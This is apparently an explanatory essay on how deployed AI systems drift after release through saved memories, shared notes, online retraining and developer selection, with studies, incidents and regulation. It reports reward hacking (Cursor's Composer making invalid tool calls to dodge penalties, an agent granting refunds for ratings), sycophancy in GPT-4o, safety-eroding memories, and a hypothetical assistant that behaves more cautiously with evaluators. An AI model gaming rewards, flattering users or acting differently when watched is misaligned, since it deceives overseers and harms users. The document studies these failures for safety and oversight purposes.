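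Across six games, EvoTest earned on average 47% of the available points with one Actor model and 50% with another. An agent that didn't learn earned 11% and 12%, and the best method that evolved only the prompt earned 34% and 36%. Reinforcement learning on the weights after each game earned 30%, but with a different and probably weaker model. In a fairer comparison on three games, with the same model throughout, EvoTest earned 35% and reinforcement learning earned 31%, though reinforcement learning did slightly better on one game. Part of EvoTest's original advantage therefore came from the models. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since an EvoTest update took 20 to 30 seconds and a weight update took 5 to 10 minutes on four high-end chips.

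Rewriting the prompt mattered most. Without it, the score on the game *Detective* fell from 94% to 52%, while without the memory it fell to 82%. Since every attempt was at the same game, these results don't show whether the lessons would help with a different one.

### When saved experience makes agents less safe

EvoTest selects configurations only by their score. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how this kind of self-improvement affects safety. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, and they tested four parts of an agent that could change.

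| What could change | Compared with | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through training on self-generated data | The same models before this training | Several safety benchmarks | Safety fell in every model |
| Memory, over three rounds of coding tasks | The same agent without the memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | The original one-step workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | Fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
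| Tools that the agent wrote and reused | Nothing | Unsafe outcomes in 25 test cases | 65.5% on average across eight models |

Training on self-generated data is fine-tuning, while the other three kinds of change leave the weights unchanged. The result for tools has no baseline, so it shows that agents often write or use tools insecurely, but not that keeping those tools makes the agents less safe.

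The memory result is striking because the agent had saved only strategies for fixing ordinary software bugs. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below their original level. In a separate customer service simulation, an agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began using refunds to get good ratings. This was a single simulated history, but it shows how one stored episode can abruptly change an agent's behaviour.

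Adding memories also makes the context longer, which might by itself weaken a model's caution. Zhao and colleagues checked this by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In their test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web tasks without memories, 51% with them, and 38% with the extra instructions. Four other models showed the same pattern. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories, even though all of them were from harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that such memories describe how to complete tasks but seldom when to stop. Retrieving more of them made agents even less safe. Memories of refusing harmful tasks made agents safer, but also led them to refuse harmless ones.

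Mao and colleagues studied a different danger, where a saved skill causes harm during an ordinary request. Their agents worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, then three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the skill library carried over. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Agents that ran the same tasks without saving skills caused almost no harm. Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones cut average harm from 13.1% to 1.5%.

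That last figure is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience was enough to reduce safety, because the two experiments ended with different requests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, harmless experience made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. Mao and colleagues' final requests were harmless, and an agent usually needed a bad skill to do damage.

Mao and colleagues also tested a repair that deletes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill and retires skills that later cause harm. On one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but task completion fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that first checked whether each repaired skill still worked reduced harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%. Running the same controls with information only about usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so much of the benefit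 may come from removing bad skills of any kind.

Feedback can steer what accumulates in an agent's memory. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories that mixed correct and misleading entries, then added each response to the memory over three rounds. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, unsafe responses rose from 71.6% to 87.8%. Without this feedback, they rose only from 75.9% to 80.1%. On question-answering tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27.3% of the time without memory and 67.0% with it in the first round. But on tool-use tasks, the two models tested did about as badly without memory, so memory can't explain their failures there.

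### Selection among stored ideas

When many agents share a memory, their contexts have room for only some of its entries. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a scoring program can determine which entries an agent sees and which ones the software keeps when it condenses the store. An agent that succeeds with an entry may also write new entries based on it. Ideas that agents often retrieve and rewrite can thus gain influence over every agent that reads the store.

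Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call a memory heritable if it lasts long enough to be reloaded, affects behaviour, and can reach other agents, sessions or versions. They compare four ways of deciding what persists: keeping everything, using automatic tests, having software enforce principles that people wrote, and asking a person to approve each entry. In the system they describe, a file that kept everything held three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. They recommend marking a false entry as superseded and keeping it on record, so that agents can also learn from the correction. Their evidence comes from one running system and doesn't show that human approval works better than the alternatives.

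A small example shows how selection could work here. Suppose a hundred copies of the coding assistant share ten notes. Nine advise asking for permission and one advises skipping it. For each task, a copy follows a note chosen at random. If the user is satisfied, the software saves another copy of that note and deletes one of the old ten at random. Users are satisfied 80% of the time when the assistant asks and every time when it skips, so the skipping note has a relative advantage of $r = 1/0.8 = 1.25$. Its chance of eventually taking over all $N = 10$ places is

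$$\frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - 1/r^{N}} \approx 0.22$$

If the note takes over, all hundred copies will skip the check, with no change to any weights. This happens in 22% of cases, and in the other 78% the note dies out by chance. If users liked both kinds of behaviour equally, the note would still take over 10% of the time.

An idea's spread is weak evidence that selection favoured it, because language models may also push ideas in a particular direction whenever they rewrite them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem about a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes. In that experiment, the better-scoring half of the agents survived each round and advised newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o, but the design couldn't separate the effect of selection from bias in how the models wrote new strategies.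 The later study therefore adds a neutral condition, without selection, for comparison.

Cultural selection of this kind could matter more as agents improve. The behavioral selection model explains motivations by what training reinforces, but in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen notes that much of human motivation comes from cultural evolution instead. Mallen expects the same to become true of AI systems once they are coherent and stable enough, particularly if they gain better memory and communication between copies. At the time, Mallen thought AI systems still tended to lose coherence in very long contexts, where errors accumulate instead of being corrected.

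### The July 2025 Grok incident

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its posts were public, so one reply could become part of the input for the next. This is the best-known case that looks like an idea spreading between copies of a model, but it probably has another explanation.

xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, puts the main cause elsewhere. An update on the night of July 7 accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok follow earlier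 posts in the same thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The company removed the old code and restructured the system. It also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes.

On this account, extremist language could build up within a thread because earlier posts were in Grok's context, but xAI mentions no shared memory that would have carried it between threads. Many threads went wrong at once because they all had the same faulty instructions. xAI has an interest in defending its model, and "independent" may be too strong, since a model with different weights might have resisted the same instructions. Still, the incident is much better evidence of the power of an instruction edit than of selection among ideas.

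### How this differs from selection among AI systems

Selection among stored ideas, like population-level selection, involves variants, differences in how well they persist, and inheritance. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation that has all three without copying model parameters. The agents propose rules in ordinary language, learn from one another's results and vote on which rule to adopt, and the software broadcasts the winning rule to the whole group.

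But in such a system, rules or notes multiply, while the number of AI systems of each kind can stay the same. A note can become the most common one in a store without any model gaining users. The copies that read the store also don't vary independently, so if that note is harmful, it affects all of them, and users have no unaffected copies to switch to within that system.

Central control makes some repairs easier. Whoever runs the store can delete a bad note for every copy at once, provided they also find the entries derived from it. But central control also makes good notes easy to lose. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that once a store has dropped a safety rule, later agents have no record that it existed.

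## Updates to systems already in use

After release, a vendor can change a product's weights, its context or both, usually without changing the name customers see. A safety test evaluates the system as it was at the time, so how far the result still holds depends on what the vendor has changed since.

### Four kinds of deployment update

Some updates change only a product's instructions or its routing (which model handles each request). The tested model is still in use, but as part of a different system. When xAI accidentally restored Grok's old instructions in July 2025, tests of Grok under the newer instructions were no longer a good guide to what it would post.

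Changing how requests are routed between models can change a product's behaviour even when the models and their instructions stay the same. Suppose a vendor sends 90% of dangerous requests to a model that refuses 98% of them, and the other 10% to a cheaper model that refuses 90%. The product refuses 97.2% overall. If the vendor then splits the requests evenly to save money, the product refuses only 94%. Retesting each model separately would give the same results as before, so only a test of the whole product would reveal the drop.

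When a developer replaces a checkpoint, the new one is a different model, and the old test results no longer describe the model in use. The developer can fix this by testing the new checkpoint before releasing it. Outsiders may not notice the replacement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under that name.

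In scheduled fine-tuning on user feedback, a developer gathers ratings or conversations, trains a new checkpoint on them, tests it and releases it. The weights then stay fixed until the next release, so the test results can apply to the model in use for weeks or months. But this training can reinforce whatever behavior users happen to reward. Developers can also use user data to train a new model. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, which included records of people working with its coding tools.

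In online learning, developers repeat the cycle so quickly that they use feedback on the morning's checkpoint to train the afternoon's. Test results may therefore be out of date within a few hours. Writers also call this continual learning, especially when they mean a model that keeps its old abilities while it learns new ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's accounts of one GPT-4o update show how scheduled fine-tuning on user feedback can go wrong even when the developer tests the right model. According to the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening,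 ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. CNN reported the exchange, and *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* quotes it.

OpenAI trains such an update from a pretrained base model, and its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

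A simple calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately could do this. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

$$R = w\,r_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{user}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the main signal. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. With $w = 0.8$, the honest reply earns 0.15 more than the flattering one. Now let three separate changes each take 0.1 off $w$. Any one of them leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.075, so a developer who tested them one at a time would see no problem. All three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.075, and reinforcement learning would begin to favour it.

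The finished model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the evaluation and A/B test results and released the update.

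None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The A/B test's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well on them whether or not its replies were good for people.

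The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours. The repair therefore used two kinds of deployment update, a fast change to the context and a slower change to the weights.

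OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, then a few days later gave a fuller account in which several changes acted together. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI also said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The evidence for a gap in the tests is much stronger, because OpenAI released a model that had passed them and withdrew it within days.

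Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not proactively announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### A count of published updates

Updates of this sort are common, and developers seldom present them as safety measures. *Proportional oversight*, an analysis by the think tank The Future Society that appeared on the OECD.AI website, covers 143 changelogs (developers' published notes on what they changed) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorts the updates into eight types and compares each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Systemic risk here means large-scale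 harm that could spread through the many products and services built on a model.

One study found that 61.1% of the updates it examined could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. Updated models also scored higher than the original releases, by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level science questions and 32.3% on mathematics.

The 61.1% is the share of updates that the analysts judged could raise risk, based on the type of change rather than measured harm. Their broad category includes new features, greater capabilities and wider availability, so adding web search to a chatbot or launching an app on another phone could count. The analysis may also miss important changes because it depends on what developers choose to publish. OpenAI, for example, admitted that its release notes for GPT-4o had contained too little information. The figures suggest that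 developers often change models between named releases in ways that could affect risk, and that a regulator that reviews only new models would miss those changes.

*Proportional oversight* recommends a full risk assessment when an update adds capabilities or features or takes a model to a new platform, and a lighter one or none for minor improvements. The GPT-4o update would have been hard to place in this scheme beforehand, because OpenAI thought it was making a subtle improvement to the model's personality.

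### Retraining from live use

Cursor has described two models that it trained by online learning. One is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. It handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

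$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

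Frequent releases are part of this method. To calculate an unbiased update, the training algorithm needs suggestions from the model it is about to change. Each update alters the model, so data from the previous version starts to become outdated. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users to collect data for the next step. It could pause for several weeks of safety testing between steps, but it would lose much of the method's benefit.

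The other model is Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, which gets a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle uses billions of tokens from users' interactions, and that Cursor releases a checkpoint only if its tests show no significant regressions. At that pace, the tests have to fit into a few hours.

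In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These results are useful for a product, but they closely resemble the signals that Cursor uses as rewards. As with GPT-4o, this kind of comparison could miss a fault that users like or don't notice.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to open a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

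The other exploit looked like good behaviour. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed from its monitoring that the model was editing less, so it changed the reward. If the coding assistant that asks before deleting files had gone through the same training, it might have asked increasingly often, and an engineer could easily have mistaken this for growing caution.

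Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users need their work done and will object. This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls, which annoy people, but much less so for flattery, which GPT-4o's users rated highly, or for skipping a permission check when nothing goes wrong.

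It is harder to tell how common online learning is in late 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on November 30. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March, so their account doesn't show whether the retraining has continued under the new owner.

The clearest statements on general-purpose assistants are about a year old. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agreed the following month. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But Patel complained that year, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs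 learning on the job*, that labs were throwing away their most valuable data. Cursor's models remain the clearest public examples, and the leading general-purpose assistants still seem to change mainly through separate releases.

One obstacle to online learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Another is that customers want consistency. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart says that fixed weights help people trust AI because what worked yesterday should work today. Online learning may also prove unnecessary. Patel describes the argument that a model with a long enough context could keep six months of job experience there, without any change to its weights. The system would still change after evaluators tested it, but they would have to look for the change in its context.

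### When an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual order of work as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and deploying it. Because the weights are frozen, a government institute's report on a model can apply to the model people later use. With online learning, the report covers only one checkpoint and becomes less reliable as the model keeps changing.

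The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. It talks to security researchers and becomes better at exploiting software flaws, so its capability test is out of date. It may also learn to recognise evaluators by their formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously with them than with ordinary users.

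CodeBot's refusals weaken too. When it turns down a request, some users reply that they are security professionals with a legitimate reason, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns that giving way to such replies is usually rewarded. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. The GPT-4o update makes this more believable, because a reward based on users' reactions seems to have made that model more agreeable. But the CodeBot story is an illustration, and the size of the effect would depend on the reward and on how many refusals the training data included.

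Developers could test the model continuously, but the Initiative warns that the model could then learn from the tests. It might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Developers could reduce this danger by keeping the test conversations out of the training data.

The Initiative also suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A breach would trigger a new evaluation. Which updates are blocked depends on the version they are compared with. Suppose the tested model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, each update lowers the rate by half a percentage point, and the developer blocks any update that lowers it by more than one point. Every update passes if the developer compares it with the previous version, but the third is blocked if the developer compares it with the tested version.

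| Version | Refusal rate | Fall from the previous version | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | none | none |
| After update 1 | 97.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| After update 2 | 97.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| After update 3 | 96.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| After update 12 | 92.0% | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

If the developer compares each version with its predecessor, all 12 updates pass. By the end the model complies with 8% of dangerous requests, four times as many as at the start. If the developer compares each version with the original, the third update breaches the limit. More generally, let $q_t$ be the refusal rate after update $t$ and $\varepsilon$ the largest fall allowed in one step. Comparisons with the predecessor guarantee only that

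$$q_0 - q_n \le n\varepsilon$$

and this allowance grows with every update. A limit of $\delta$ measured from the original guarantees $q_0 - q_n \le \delta$ however many updates there are.

Small steps are also difficult to measure. If the developer tests each version on 1,000 fresh prompts, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 0.6 points between two versions with the same true refusal rate. A real fall of 0.5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. To detect it at two standard errors, the developer would need about 7,000 prompts for each version. The six-point fall over 12 updates would be obvious even with 1,000 prompts per version.

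How often a system is updated determines how soon this matters. Twelve updates take two and a half days at Composer's fastest pace, but would take more than two years at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates. The falls also don't necessarily add up. OpenAI describes starting from a pretrained base model when it trains an update, and in that case a tendency in the last version's weights doesn't automatically pass to the next, though it could still return through the same data or reward signals. In online learning, each checkpoint starts from the one before, so small changes can accumulate directly.

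A drift bound covers only what the developer measures. A limit on changes in how often the model refuses dangerous requests would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversations. The average refusal rate can also stay the same while a model refuses more requests about weapons and fewer about cyberattacks. A fixed reference will sometimes block a good update, such as when the original model refused too many harmless requests. The developer therefore needs a way to approve a new reference openly.

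The Initiative also proposes keeping a detailed log of what a model has learned from deployment. After an incident, the log would help investigators find the update that introduced the fault, though it can't prevent drift. It would be most useful alongside saved checkpoints. The Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery, which is fair if the developer wants to keep everything else the model has learned. Restoring an old checkpoint is far easier, as OpenAI showed, but it discards every useful change made since.

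The Initiative would also separate stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from components that learn. IBM describes two pieces of related technical work. Elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method from 2017, slows changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Hope, a Google prototype, has parts that update at different rates. Goodhart says Google's results don't solve forgetting. The separation would also have to hold in the model's behaviour. If a fixed component decides what to refuse using information from a learning component, the learning component can change what the model refuses without changing the protected weights.

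Lastly, regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous certification, monitoring the model as it changes. The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could make this easier by checking whether the mechanisms behind refusal have survived each update. It acknowledges that mature tools for this don't exist. The approach also depends on researchers being able to find all the mechanisms that matter, including any that could override a refusal.

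All these remedies are easier to apply when everyone uses the same checkpoint, as Composer's users did. Wilf-Townsend considers a future in which each customer's copy learns separately, so there would be at least as many models as users. An evaluator would then need to test individual copies or limit how far any copy could change.

### When the law treats a changed system as new

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, and for general-purpose models. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines this modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment,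 and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

The Act also allows for systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment and technical documentation covered them. A recruitment tool could retrain on new applications every month without a fresh assessment, as long as it changed only in the ways the provider had specified. The Act also requires providers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs.

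This approach resembles a drift bound, and its usefulness depends on the plan's reference point. If the plan lets each version be slightly worse than the last, it permits the slide from 98% to 92%. The definition refers to a single change and gives no method for adding up a series of small ones. The Act leaves the practical details to guidelines from the European Commission.

Most of these rules don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only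 if its provider significantly changes its design afterwards. According to the Act's recitals, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the test for substantial modification will also determine whether the rules cover many older systems.

For general-purpose models, the duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The fixed threshold is the Act's figure of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk, and the guidelines' indicative figure of $10^{23}$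 for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes about a millionth of the compute used to train the model on 10 trillion. Yet Betley and colleagues needed only a small set of insecure code to produce emergent misalignment. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used to make a change and is a poor guide to its effect. Heavier training can come closer to the threshold. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and whether this made Cursor a provider under the guidelines would depend on how much compute Cursor's own training added.

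By contrast, when the original developer makes any change to its own model after the main pretraining run, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The sycophantic GPT-4o would therefore not have counted as a new model. The developer's duties continue through such updates, but under the EU's code of practice it can do less new assessment when a derived model is no more capable and no less safe than the original.

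California's SB 53 counts the compute from both original training and later fine-tuning when determining which models it covers. Wilf-Townsend points out that any rule of this type works less well if models gain abilities through use, because the compute that went into a model before release becomes a worse guide to what it can do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance, though only for medical devices. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the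 manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of a disease in medical scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, with each version released only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a separate set of test images. Using the software to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan and normally need a new application.

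The American statute also deals with one form of cumulative drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared. A series of planned changes therefore can't gradually lower the standard for the next product.

Such plans suit a narrow device better than a general-purpose assistant. The maker of a scan reader can name its task, its likely changes and an acceptable error rate. OpenAI could have written a plan for GPT-4o that set limits for its performance on mathematics and coding and its handling of dangerous requests, and the April update might have met all of them.

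Online learning also makes it harder to decide who has modified a system. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and the model then gradually learns to discriminate from an insurance agent's everyday use. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the weights. If the tool set prices for life or health insurance, the EU would class it as high-risk. If the software company had planned and documented the learning, the change would not count as a substantial modification, and the company would remain the provider. If the learning went beyond the plan, a court might have to decide whether the agent had modified the system simply by using it.

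## Selection by developers among candidate models

Developers usually choose the model they release from several candidates. They try different data and settings, save checkpoints during training, and compare the results. The candidates are typically good at different things, so the developer has to compromise when it picks the official one, as Singh, Nan and colleagues note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

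These comparisons form an outer loop around training, in which the developer decides which of the trained models to keep, copy or release. It runs more slowly than the inner loop, in which examples or rewards change a model's weights, often thousands of times. Researchers call the number of inner steps between two outer decisions the interval.

Training and selection among checkpoints can favour different behaviour. Suppose a vendor trains its coding assistant on single tasks, so that nothing after a task affects the reward. It then releases the checkpoint whose trial users are most active after a month. Writing code that only the assistant can easily maintain would earn no extra reward in training, but a checkpoint that did so might keep users coming back, which would lead the vendor to release it.

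### Population-based training

Developers usually run the outer loop by hand. Population-based training automates it. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training process, such as the learning rate. One version, for agents that learn to play games, works like this:

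1. Between 10 and 80 models start training in parallel, each with its own weights and settings.
2. After an interval of one to ten million steps of play, the software ranks the models by their recent scores.
3. Each model in the bottom 20% gives up its weights and settings and takes a copy of those of a random model in the top 20%.
4. The software multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and training continues.

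In population-based training with 40 models, each comparison can replace up to eight models with copies of models from the best eight. Jaderberg and colleagues compared this with training the same number of models on random settings and keeping the best. Population-based training raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of three-dimensional games, but only from 36% to 39% on small *StarCraft II* tasks. Copying only the weights or only the settings worked less well than copying both. Copying weights helped partly because when one agent found a useful strategy by chance, others soon inherited it.

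Selection in an outer loop can push models towards something their training never rewarded, because the score that determines which models are copied can differ from the quantity that training optimises. In a translation experiment, gradient updates improved each model's predictions, while BLEU scores determined which models were copied. BLEU is a standard measure of translation quality that gradient methods usually can't optimise directly.

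The outer loop can also select for short-term gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run. Population-based training instead favours whatever scores best at the next comparison, so it can end with a worse model.

### An outer loop that reverses what training teaches

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiment on how an outer loop can change behaviour. They studied systems whose outputs affect their future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. There is an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve the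 system's score, and the incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to cause the shift however long training lasted.

Researchers tested whether an outer loop could reveal a hidden incentive by building a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a model plays against its own previous action.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
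| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour here, because the model gives up present reward to improve its future situation. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to count only present reward, so they expected the model to defect.

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. After a cooperative step, for instance, it earns 1/2 instead of 0. But defecting also lowers the next reward by 1, whichever action comes next. A model that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. If $c_t$ is the probability that the model cooperates at step $t$, its expected reward is

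$$\mathbb{E}[R_t] = c_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}c_t - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The inner loop can't change $c_{t-1}$, so it raises the reward by lowering $c_t$. The outer loop compares models that have each been acting in their own way for some time. A model with a steady probability $c$ has an expected reward of $\tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which rises with $c$, so the outer loop favors a higher $c$ even though the same rewards lead the inner loop to lower it.

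Which model ranks higher depends on the length of the comparison. A model that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 1/2 once and −1/2 on each later step, or $1 - T/2$ in total over $T$ steps. A steady cooperator earns 0. The defector is ahead after one step, level after two and behind after three. In the experiment, population-based training ranked models only by their reward on the last step of the interval, but the length of the interval had a similar effect. If it was longer than one step, a steady defector had also defected on the previous step, so it earned −1/2 on the last one.

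The models almost never learned to cooperate without an outer loop, but they often did with population-based training if the population was large and the interval between rounds of copying was short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative model for the others to copy, and a shorter interval leaves the inner loop less time to train the cooperation away.

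A test with supervised learning gave a similar result. The model had to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would stop varying on the next step and become easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but reduced the error later. Models trained the ordinary way didn't accept the higher error now to reduce it later, but models from population-based training with large populations often did.

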